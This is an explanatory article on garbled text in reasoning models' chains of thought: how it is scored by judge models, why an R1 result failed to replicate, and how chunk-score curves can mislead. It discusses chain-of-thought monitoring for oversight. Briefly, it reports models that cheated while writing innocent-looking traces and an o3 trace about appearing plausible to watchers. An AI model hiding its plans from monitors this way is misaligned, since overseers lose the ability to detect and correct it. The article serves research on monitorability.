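# Garbled text late in the reasoning traces of open models: how to measure it, check it and interpret it

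## What was reported, and the terms needed to judge it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. If a user asks how many products a chemical reaction yields, the model may write several thousand words of trial, correction and recalculation, and then a short reply. The working is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call its chain of thought.

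Most reasoning traces read like a person thinking aloud about a problem. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that several models begin this way and then drift into garbled text, meaning words or fragments with no recoverable sense in context, before giving a clear final answer. Part of that report has since failed to replicate. In April 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment on the best-known of the models, DeepSeek-R1, using a different company's servers, and in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) described traces that were readable throughout. Jose accepted the criticism. Four days later a second rerun, *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), also failed to reproduce the R1 result but got illegible traces from QwQ, another model Jose had tested, much as he had.

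### How training leaves the wording free

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software draws one token using these probabilities and appends it to the text. Both the reasoning trace and the answer are produced this way. In DeepSeek's models, a pair of tags marks where the reasoning begins and ends.

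*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how such traces come about. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it into a first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. R1-Zero's score had two parts of equal weight. One rewarded a correct final answer, which a program could check against the known result or by running test cases. The other rewarded putting the reasoning inside the tags. The training was outcome-based because nothing graded the reasoning itself.

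For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of the whole attempt according to this one number, even though an attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to twice that late in training.

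Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed the work for *Nature*, told Science News that, as a result, every token that contributed to a correct answer earns reward, even if some steps were tangents or dead ends (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, 2025). By the same logic, nonsense that happened to precede a correct answer would also earn reward.

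One term in the training objective does weakly discourage changes in wording, by penalising the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek-AI gave that penalty a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement.

The method raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI therefore began training the successor model, R1, with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. These changes made R1's wording less free than R1-Zero's. However, the reward only counts words in the target language, so a string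 of unrelated English nouns would earn it in full when that language is English.

### Running somebody else's model

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes QwQ and the Qwen series, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained network. The largest models need more hardware than most researchers have, so people often buy access from a provider, a company that runs an open model on its own servers. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of several providers.

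Two providers that advertise the same model may return different text. One may have used quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. The label "fp8" means eight bits per number. A provider may also have misconfigured its software, which no label will show.

The customer has settings to choose as well. The one that matters most here is temperature, which decides how often the software draws tokens that the model considers unlikely. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the software draws it with probability

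$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low $T$ concentrates the draws on the favourites, and a high $T$ spreads them out. Each token drawn becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one bad draw can make further bad draws more likely. DeepSeek-AI ran into trouble of this kind during R1's own training: in the second stage of reinforcement learning it cut the temperature from 1 to 0.7, because higher values gave incoherent text.

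A garbled trace from a rented model could therefore have at least three sources: the training, the provider's setup and the sampling settings. Only garbling caused by the training would be evidence about reasoning models in general.

### The 2025 study

Jose tested 14 models. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were comparisons. Two were distillations of R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. The other two were DeepSeek-V3, from the same family as R1's base model, and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

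All of them answered questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that are normally multiple-choice. Jose removed the answer choices to make the test harder, so his accuracy figures are not comparable with the scores that developers publish. He collected at least 198 samples per model. He then used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's text) to give the traces an illegibility score, where higher means harder to read.

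One trace in his forum post on the paper shows what he had found. R1 was asked about the reaction of a form of bromobenzene with sodium amide in liquid ammonia. Its trace begins "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed", which GPT-4o scored at 1. Later the sentences get shorter, and then unrelated words appear in them. A word that should have been "benzyne" breaks off halfway and is followed by the name of the composer Sibelius. Near the end, a passage that scored 8 includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The model reaches an answer, 2, in the middle of this text.

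Jose's main claims were these:

- Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible traces, and always returned to legible text afterwards.
- Later portions of a trace were much more likely to be illegible than the opening, which was usually very clear.
- Harder questions drew more illegible text, even after he adjusted for the length of the trace.
- DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text, from which Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

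He also argued that the models get some use out of the strange text, since QwQ gave more wrong answers when he cut its traces off where the text began to decay and made it answer immediately. He did not think the text was a superior private language. Across repeated samples of the same questions, legibility and correctness were almost unrelated.

The return to clear prose in the answer is the oddest feature of the report. If the model had simply become incoherent after thousands of tokens, its answer should be incoherent too. Jose made this point, and conjectured instead that a model's habit of writing legibly is strongest at the start of an output and weakens as the text becomes less like its training data. Much of the interest of this conjecture depends on the garbling being a property of the model.

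### Why anyone needs the trace to be readable

AI developers have begun to use reasoning traces for oversight. If a model plans to cheat on a task and writes the plan down, another model or a person can read it and step in. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI lists this kind of monitoring as one layer of its safety approach, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. If a page of the trace is garbled, a monitor can tell only that it is garbled, not what the model was planning.

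An operator could use that fact to reject any output whose trace does not make sense, but *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the difficulty with this policy. If the garbled text is load-bearing, meaning that it contributes to the answer and that accuracy falls without it, then rejecting it lowers performance, and a developer in a competitive market may be unwilling to accept the loss. If the text is not load-bearing, the loss is small and a developer could train the text away.

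Training models not to write garbled text has its own risk. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for bad reasoning in the trace still cheated, but wrote innocent-looking traces. This is a good reason for developers to leave the trace out of the reward, but doing so also allows the wording to drift.

The question first came up with closed models. Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that evaluate frontier AI, had seen phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the traces of OpenAI models whose final answers were legible. OpenAI does not give the public access to those traces, so outsiders who want to study the behaviour need an open model that shows it, which explains much of the interest in R1 and QwQ. The comparison needs care, because a badly configured R1 server could produce text that resembles the OpenAI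 traces but has an unrelated cause.

Readability is only a first requirement. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions: whether a trace is accessible, whether it reflects the computation inside the model, and whether a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for. In one of the paper's case studies, on security vulnerabilities, a monitor with access to the reference answer still did no better than always guessing the most common label. One commenter on *What counts as illegible reasoning?* went further, and suspected that legible traces mislead us about how a model reasons. Even if that is right, garbled traces are no less of a problem, because a monitor that reads for meaning needs text it can understand.

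### The order of events

The argument ran mostly through forum posts, and several of them correct earlier ones, so the dates matter.

- October 2025: Jose runs R1 on GPQA Diamond (the results folder bears the date 14 October) and releases the paper. A forum post summarises it.
- 6 January 2026: *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), a project from the research mentorship programme SPAR, reports on training distillations of R1 on mathematics. Several setups, especially those with high temperatures, gave high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens.
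- 19 April 2026: nostalgebraist, who had already told Jose in a comment that the R1 samples looked like the product of a faulty server, publishes the rerun. With the provider changed and Jose's code otherwise as it was, the average illegibility score drops from 4.3 to 2.3.
- After 19 April 2026: Jose replies that he finds it "pretty convincing" that bad inference setups contaminated his results, and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He thinks the results for the Qwen models depend less on the provider, but says he is not confident of it.
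- 23 April 2026: *What counts as illegible reasoning?* appears, with the second failure on R1 and the successful rerun of QwQ.

Both reruns failed to reproduce Jose's R1 result, and both used the same provider, Novita. Of Jose's four illegible reasoning models, neither rerun covered Qwen3 235B or R1-Zero. R1-Zero would have been the most informative test because it had the fewest constraints on its wording, but by April 2026 no provider offered it through an API, the usual way of sending requests to a hosted model.

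QwQ is the only model whose result a second person has reproduced, and that person reproduced only the scores. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also found that GPT-4o tended to give QwQ's traces higher illegibility scores when they switched into Chinese that made sense in context or when they backtracked. A trace with no garbled text can therefore get a high illegibility score.

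## Deciding what counts as illegible and scoring it

At least six kinds of text can give a reasoning trace a high illegibility score. Some would prevent a monitor from working out what a model is planning, while others are only tedious to read. The score is a single number, so it does not show which kind of text produced it.

### Six kinds of text that are hard to read

Ordinary confusion is the least serious cause of a high illegibility score. When the forum user lbernick reran R1 for *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, the trace with the highest score, a 5, was about a four-step organic synthesis. The model worked out fairly early which atoms bond to which. It then spent thousands of words on their arrangement in space, repeatedly revised its answer, and wrote "I'm going to give up on absolute configuration." A chemist or a monitor could follow all of this.

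Models also get stuck in loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of statements, and reports that statement loops are significantly more common in reasoning models than in other language models. A loop wastes tokens, but a monitor can find it by counting repeated phrases, and it contains little that the monitor could miss. Loops should still be counted separately from illegible text, because a study that combined them could get the effect of temperature wrong. All the open reasoning models in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) looped at low temperatures, whereas Jose recalled, in a comment quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, that a low temperature made illegible traces rarer.

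Switching languages is a problem only for a monitor that cannot read both. An invented example is "the double bond is gone, 所以 C2 can't react", where 所以 means "so". Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, are unsure how far such mixing counts as drift away from human language, since bilingual people do it too. Language mixing may still be a warning sign. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as quoted by a commenter on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours*, non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, but they were more frequent where the reasoning had degraded into loops.

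Clipped shorthand is ungrammatical but still understandable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gives this example: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A monitor can read that with little trouble. Jargon makes shorthand harder to read, though usually not impossible. Sullivan and Koller cite a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

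A recurring odd vocabulary is more of a problem. The best-known case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which fills parts of its traces with words such as "vantage", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade". Readers can work out what some of its unusual usage means. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025), quotes a trace in which o3 writes that it wants "to appear plausible to watchers", and the context suggests that these are people who might be checking on it. But o3 also writes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and 1a3orn finds it hard to see how such text could amount to thought. According to a commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours*, "overshadow" is up to 60,000 times more frequent in o3's traces than in ordinary web text.

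A monitor's ability to interpret this vocabulary depends on how dense it is. Jose thinks that a monitor familiar with other o3 traces could learn what "watchers" means and flag it. He is less hopeful about denser passages. When he asked a Claude model from before Claude 4 to explain an illegible passage from his paper, it replied that it was confused. A current model might do better, but he adds that the researchers who published the o3 traces often could not pick out the important words either.

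The last kind is what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", in which the words look almost randomly drawn from the model's whole vocabulary. One of Jose's R1 traces contains the phrase "graphite (not loser winkels include honey". Token soup still contains a few relevant words, such as the names of chemicals, and sometimes the answer, but the steps that should connect them are missing. Token soup and the densest o3 passages are garbled text in the strict sense, and a monitor cannot read them, though a capable one can cope with the other kinds.

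### What the scores mean in practice

To grade a trace with a judge model, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the scale, includes the trace, and asks for a score and a short explanation. Jose also split traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace, and had GPT-4o grade each chunk separately. The passages below come from R1's trace on the bromobenzene question.

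| Score | Passage | What a reader faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I think that's 2-deuterio-1-bromobenzene" | Ordinary prose |
| 3 | "So unless dimerization occurs." | Some condensed text, still easy to follow |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" | A stray word in a sentence whose sense survives |
| 7 | "elimination of HBr sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" | Terms from the question, with much of the argument between them lost |

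In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose describes text that scores above 5 as "pretty difficult to monitor". That description seems fair for these passages.

However, GPT-4o also gives a 5 to much milder text. Three traces in nostalgebraist's rerun scored 5, and *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* prints the judge's explanations. The reasons given were a wordy account of SMILES (a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters) in one trace, convoluted naming of a chemical in another, and repetition and unclear phrasing in the third. A 5 may therefore mean that a trace contains out-of-place words, such as a composer's name in the middle of a molecule, or only that its discussion of chemistry is wordy.

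A model that is always slightly muddled can have the same average score as one whose traces range from clear to very garbled, as R1's did (its original average was 4.3, with a standard deviation of 2.1). The share of traces above a threshold is more informative, provided that other people can check it. Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of R1's traces were in the most illegible band. Because Jose published the individual scores, nostalgebraist could recalculate the share with scores of 7 or more. It was 20.3% in the run whose average matches the paper's, and the reason for the gap is unknown.

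### What the judge responds to

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* examines the judge most closely. lbernick first checked whether GPT-4o had changed since 2025 by having it regrade all the original R1 traces from GPQA. The new scores were largely consistent with the old ones, which rules out a change in the judge as the reason lbernick's own R1 traces scored so much better than Jose's.

A judge can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so lbernick also had several other models score QwQ's traces with Jose's original prompt. Their scores differed significantly, and because the prompt and traces were the same each time, the differences came from how each model judged legibility. An illegibility score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

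To find out what influenced GPT-4o's scores, lbernick ran text searches on its explanations for them and on QwQ's traces. For language switching, lbernick looked for phrases such as "non-English" and "mixed language" in the explanations and for Chinese characters in the traces. Traces with 100 or more Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high score. Explanations for higher scores also mentioned language switching more often, which suggests that the Chinese itself raised the scores.

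The Chinese mostly made sense. lbernick drew a random sample of the traces with non-Latin characters and asked GPT-4o-mini to translate the foreign snippets and say whether they were coherent in context. Almost all of them were, according to the model. No one who reads Chinese checked its judgments, and a language model may find a plausible meaning in text that has none. Still, if QwQ's Chinese had been meaningless, even a lenient model should have rejected more of it.

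The search for confusion worked the same way, counting expressions such as "hmm", "hold on" and "maybe I" in the traces, and words such as "backtrack", "hesitation" and "circular" in the explanations. Traces with many hedging words tended to get high scores, and GPT-4o's explanations cited confusion more often at higher scores. This evidence is harder to interpret because long traces on hard questions contain more hedging and also give the text more room to become garbled, so some of the high scores may be deserved. GPT-4o's explanations are the better evidence, though they may not accurately describe why it gave a score.

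lbernick measured repetition by counting repeated sequences of three, four and five words or tokens, and by how far a compression program could shrink the trace. Neither measure correlated with higher scores. Odd punctuation showed no clear effect either, but only 29 samples had any.

Jose has accepted part of this criticism. In his reply to nostalgebraist, he wrote that he had received feedback about the judge inflating scores for some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He considered this a smaller problem than the faulty server. He is probably right about R1, whose original traces contain clearly illegible passages. The inflation may matter more for QwQ. Its scores stayed high in a rerun, but the rerun used the same judge, so it would have reproduced the judge's mistakes.

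### Other measures

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also uses a judge model, but has it give two grades. Legibility measures whether a person could follow the trace, and coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. Both grades run from 0 to 4, and higher is better, the reverse of Jose's scale.

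Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their full prompt, which includes worked examples about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 4 for coverage but deliberately gets 0 for legibility. The team assumes that the first person to check a trace is the user who asked the question, and wants a monitor to flag any unexpected change of language. A legibility grade of 0 can therefore mean gibberish or fluent reasoning in an unexpected language. The coverage grade helps to separate the two, since gibberish also gets 0 for coverage.

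The prompt instructs the judge not to mark down reasoning for being confused or following a wrong path. This did not entirely work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, described some of the traces it marked down for legibility as "repetitive and circular" and others as very convoluted. Better instructions may reduce the problem that lbernick found in GPT-4o, but they do not remove it.

Emmons and colleagues also tested their judge on good traces that they had deliberately damaged. They encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense that kept the grammar, or switched to another language every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. The test is easy to run, and it shows at least that the judge can detect severe damage.

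On real traces, the same judge gave R1 99.2% for legibility and Qwen3 235B 97.3%, and no trace from any of the five models scored below 2. Jose found R1 much less legible. One reason for the difference may be that Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers. They did this because a model that cannot solve a question may write badly for that reason alone. In Jose's R1 data, 42 of the 60 traces with scores of 7 or more ended in a wrong answer, so this rule would have removed most of the garbled traces. But it would have left up to 18, and a judge that can recognise nonsense should have caught some traces like these. The selection of traces therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and the studies also differed in their questions, prompts and servers. The rule is also a problem for studying garbled text because it hides any garbling that makes the model fail.

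Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replace the judge's opinion with a test. They call their measure transfer utility, and it asks whether a weaker model can finish a task when it sees only part of a stronger model's trace. They take a trace that led to a correct answer and cut it at regular intervals. At each cut, a small model reads everything up to that point, continues for up to 1,024 tokens, and gives an answer. If $\mu(x)$ is the share of these answers that are correct when the small model has seen the first $x$% of the steps, the main score is the average over all the cut-off points $X$:

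$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

If there are four cut-off points and the small model is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, the score is the average, 52.5%. A trace scores badly if it leaves out steps the small model needs, or if the small model cannot use the steps it contains. The regression rate separately measures how often reading further turns a right answer into a wrong one. Garbled text in the middle of a trace might raise this rate, although Roytburg and colleagues did not test for that.

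The study used 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.35. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked near the bottom for transfer utility, while QwQ ranked fourth.

There are two likely reasons why QwQ ranks high despite its high illegibility scores. First, transfer utility favours models that show a lot of working (its correlation with length was 0.68), and QwQ writes long traces. Second, Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, which leaves out the hard questions on which Jose saw the most illegible text.

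Transfer utility is also least informative about the kind of question that Jose used. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to act as monitors and pick out traces with wrong answers. In mathematics, monitors were right more often when they flagged traces from models with higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 for traces that had a planted error. On GPQA, this relationship disappeared after they adjusted for length. Their explanation is that a small model can check a line of algebra but does not know enough science to check a claim about chemistry. They left open whether transfer utility agrees with human readers' judgment.

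Sullivan and Koller define language drift without reference to a reader, as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between human language and a model's output. This definition is useful for proofs, but nobody can calculate the divergence for a real model because that would require the full distribution of human language.

### A scoring procedure

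No automatic measure identifies garbled text reliably, but a judge model can narrow thousands of traces down to few enough for people to read. lbernick recommends using judges as a first filter, and the steps below build on that advice.

1. Grade every trace with a judge model, in chunks, and include the traces with wrong answers. Ask for separate grades for meaningless words, other languages, repetition and confusion. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, a method for training models to reason more concisely, separate repetition from illegible text but put illegible and irrelevant text in one category, which is too coarse for this purpose. Before relying on the prompt, try it on clean traces with nonsense inserted.

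2. Grade the traces again with a judge from a different developer, using the same prompt. Even closely related judges can differ. When Emmons and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B's legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. Keep every trace that either judge marks as hard to read, and publish both sets of scores.

3. Label the language of each sentence in those traces, and set aside passages that are coherent in another language. A percentage for the whole trace is not enough, because, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out, it cannot reveal a short stretch of another language in the middle. Take care with machine translation. The same paper reports that asking a translator to render a reasoning trace produces a tidy summary, and a tidy summary of garbled text would make it look coherent. A person who reads the language should check a sample.

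4. Have people read the traces with the highest scores, along with a random sample of the rest. They need to know the subject, or they will mistake chemical notation for nonsense. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in eleven languages, had native speakers judge 179 traces and gave them a plain definition and one example of the failure to look for. There was only one reviewer per language, however, so the study could not measure whether two readers of the same trace would agree. Use at least two.

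The same study warns against treating the rate of failures in such a sample as the rate in the whole collection, because flagged traces are overrepresented in the sample. For example, suppose the judges flag 60 traces in a collection of 300. Readers go through all 60 and find garbled text in 30, then read 40 of the other 240 and find it in one. Because they read only a sixth of the unflagged traces, that one counts as six, and the estimate for the whole collection is 36 out of 300, or 12%. Dividing the 31 garbled traces by the 100 that people read would give 31%.

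## Finding where in the trace the text decays

A score for a whole trace does not show where the text becomes garbled. The location matters for finding the cause, and for a monitor, which may be able to read a plan in the clear part. Jose found that garbling comes late in a trace. This does not by itself show that something builds up in the model as it writes, because garbling that began at random moments would also be more common late in a trace.

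### Grading a trace in chunks

Jose's chunk scores, arranged in order, show how the text changes over the course of each trace. English text has roughly four characters to a token, so a 5,000-character chunk is about 1,250 tokens, and a typical trace of five to ten chunks is about 6,000 to 12,500 tokens. Jose's truncation test needed a single point of decay, and he used the point where chunks began to score 6 or more.

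R1's trace on the bromobenzene question shows what a profile can reveal. The starting molecule is a ring with a bromine atom at carbon 1 and a deuterium atom (heavy hydrogen, written D) at carbon 2. Sodium amide removes the bromine and a hydrogen or deuterium from a neighbouring carbon, leaving a reactive ring called benzyne. A nitrogen group then attaches at either end of the new bond. Standard chemistry gives three possible products, one with no deuterium and two with the deuterium in different places.

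The chunk with a score of 1 restates the question and gives the molecule another name. The chunk with a score of 3 raises the relevant possibility that benzyne "recaptures D or H in different positions", in slightly clipped prose. The chunk with a score of 5 follows the route on which the ring loses its deuterium and describes the result correctly, except that the composer's name appears in the middle of "benzyne".

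The chunk that scored 7 deals with the other route, in which hydrogen leaves from carbon 6. The deuterium should then stay where it is, but the model adds "(no D in the ring anymore)". This looks like a mistake in chemistry as well as in wording, although the surrounding text is garbled ("sulfuric Isaac"), so it is hard to be sure what the remark refers to. In the last chunk, which scored 8, the model writes "after lengthy reasoning, the number of possible organic products is", then two meaningless fragments, and then a boxed 2, which is the wrong answer.

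The decline looks smooth partly because *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* shows one representative passage for each of five scores. A profile of 1, 3, 1, 5, 1, 7, 8 would supply the same passages in the same order, even though the text would have recovered twice. Anyone who repeats the exercise should publish the score of every chunk. This trace also illustrates the method better than it illustrates R1's behavior, since no trace in nostalgebraist's rerun on another server scored above 5.

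### How a curve of chunk scores can mislead

A researcher can summarize many traces by averaging the scores of all the first chunks, then all the second chunks, and so on. But short traces have no late chunks, so the later averages include only the longer traces. Suppose 80 easy questions produce traces of four chunks, every one scoring 2, and 20 hard questions produce traces of ten chunks, every one scoring 5. The average jumps from 2.6 for chunks one to four to 5 for chunks five to ten, even though the score stays constant within every trace.

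One remedy is to compare each trace with itself, for example by subtracting the score of its first chunk from the score of its last. Another is to group traces by length and draw a separate curve for each group. In both cases, the graph should show how many traces contribute to each point, so that readers can see where the curve depends on only a few long traces.

It is best to plot where garbling begins both by token count and as a percentage of the trace, because a pattern visible on one axis can be hidden on the other. If garbling always began at token 5,000, the onsets would line up by token count but be scattered by percentage, at 83% of a 6,000-token trace and 25% of a 20,000-token one. If it always began in the last tenth of a trace, the reverse would be true. Onsets that line up by token count suggest that the amount of text matters, while onsets that line up by percentage suggest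 that nearness to the answer does. The second pattern would be more surprising, because the length of a trace is not yet settled when the model is halfway through it.

Chunk size limits how precisely anyone can locate the onset. If a chunk is clear for 4,000 characters and garbled for the last 1,000, the judge may score it as only mildly garbled, and the decay will seem to start a chunk later than it did. A harsher judge may score the whole chunk as badly garbled, and the decay will seem to start too early. Jose repeated his truncation test with 500-character chunks and got similar results, but that test measured how much accuracy he lost by cutting traces, not whether the onset had been located correctly with larger chunks.

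The drawback of smaller chunks is that they give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks, a clean trace of 50,000 characters has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm when cut into 10 chunks, and a 63% chance when cut into 100. These false alarms would accumulate along the trace, as real garbling might. A short chunk of chemistry is also easier to mistake for nonsense without the text before it.

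A sensible compromise is to score the trace in 5,000-character chunks, then divide only the region where the scores rise into 500-character pieces. The judge can see the preceding text as context but should grade only the new piece. A person can then mark the first garbled word and record its position in tokens rather than characters, because 5,000 Chinese characters contain far more tokens than 5,000 English characters.

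### What a constant rate looks like

Even with accurate onsets, a late pattern does not show that the model's behaviour changes along the trace. Imagine that garbling starts at random, at a constant rate of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and never stops once it has started. The rate is invented, and the percentages below are simple arithmetic from it. The share of traces that are garbled by the time the model has written $t$ thousand tokens is

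$$G(t) = 1 - e^{-0.05t}$$

This comes to 10% at 2,000 tokens, 39% at 10,000 and 63% at 20,000. These traces fit Jose's description of his results, with openings that are almost always clear and late parts that are often garbled. But a trace that is still clear has the same chance of becoming garbled in the next 1,000 tokens whether it has just begun or is already 15,000 tokens long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the equivalent formula for mistakes in long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a mistake is never corrected, the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls to $s$ is

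$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Even a very small rate of garbling is enough to spoil long texts. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, each token has a 0.99995 probability of success, so half of all traces would be garbled by about token 13,900.

Two changes to the assumptions give curves of a different shape. In the first, garbled text can become clear again, at a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, so that a garbled stretch lasts 5,000 tokens on average. The share of traces that are garbled at a given point is then

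$$G(t) = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.2}\left(1 - e^{-(0.05+0.2)t}\right)$$

In the second, traces never recover, but the rate of onset rises steadily from zero, reaching 0.1 per 1,000 tokens at token 10,000 and 0.2 at token 20,000.

| Tokens written | Constant rate, no recovery | Constant rate, with recovery | Rising rate, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
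| 10,000 | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 63% | 20% | 86% |

If garbled traces can recover, the curve levels off at 20%, where as many traces are becoming clear as are becoming garbled. Clear traces still become garbled at the same rate as before, so the plateau doesn't mean that the risk has passed by token 10,000.

A rising rate is easiest to see among the traces that are still clear. Under the constant rate, 39% of traces become garbled in the first 10,000 tokens, and 39% of those still clear become garbled in the next 10,000. Under the rising rate, the figures are 39% and 78%. On a graph of the logarithm of the share still clear, a constant rate gives a straight line and a rising rate gives a line that bends downwards.

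*LongProc* (2025), a benchmark for long outputs that follow a set procedure, uses this test. It takes each model's accuracy on outputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, extends the straight line that a constant error rate would give, and compares that line with accuracy on longer outputs. The models generally fell below the line, so their error rate was higher in longer outputs, although Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to it on two tasks. The errors were wrong entries, but the method would also apply to garbled text.

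Real traces end at different lengths, so the practical way to calculate the onset rate in an interval is to divide the number of new onsets by the number of clear tokens the models wrote there. If traces that are clear at token 8,000 produce a total of 300,000 clear tokens before token 10,000, and 15 of those traces become garbled in that interval, the rate is 15 divided by 300, or 0.05 onsets per 1,000 clear tokens.

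Mixing different questions can distort this rate in either direction. Suppose half of the traces become garbled at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens and half at 0.2. The combined rate starts at about 0.105 but falls to 0.035 by token 10,000, because most of the traces with the higher rate are already garbled and no longer counted. If easy questions also produce shorter traces, a growing share of the traces that remain come from hard questions, and the combined rate may rise instead. Estimating the rate separately for each question avoids both problems but requires many samples per question. Jose collected 100 per question from QwQ to compare legibility with correctness, and a set of that size would work well here.

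A constant error rate per token may also be the wrong starting point. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens that the rest of the text depends on, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length, so the error rate per token should fall as a text gets longer. The paper also notes that models routinely correct themselves partway through an answer. However, it covers factual and logical errors, and a model might find it harder to correct a sentence that has lost its meaning. A constant rate is still a useful baseline because it is the simplest assumption that produces the late pattern. A researcher should show that the data depart from this baseline before explaining why a model gets worse as it writes.

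### Why garbling might become more likely

The most familiar explanation for a rising rate is that one badly sampled token makes another more likely. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any odd tokens.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found signs of this before reasoning models existed. The entropy per token drifted sharply upwards in model-generated text. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the measurement on four families of newer models as they continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions.

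The result is convincing because Cao and colleagues also tested the models on human text. There, the models' average error in predicting each token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, whereas entropy climbed on text the models had generated themselves. Both kinds of text were the same length, so length alone cannot explain the rise. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that works normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data, and from then on samples from a much more random distribution. As in the constant-rate calculation above, average entropy rises steadily along the text even though the chance of a first derailment never changes.

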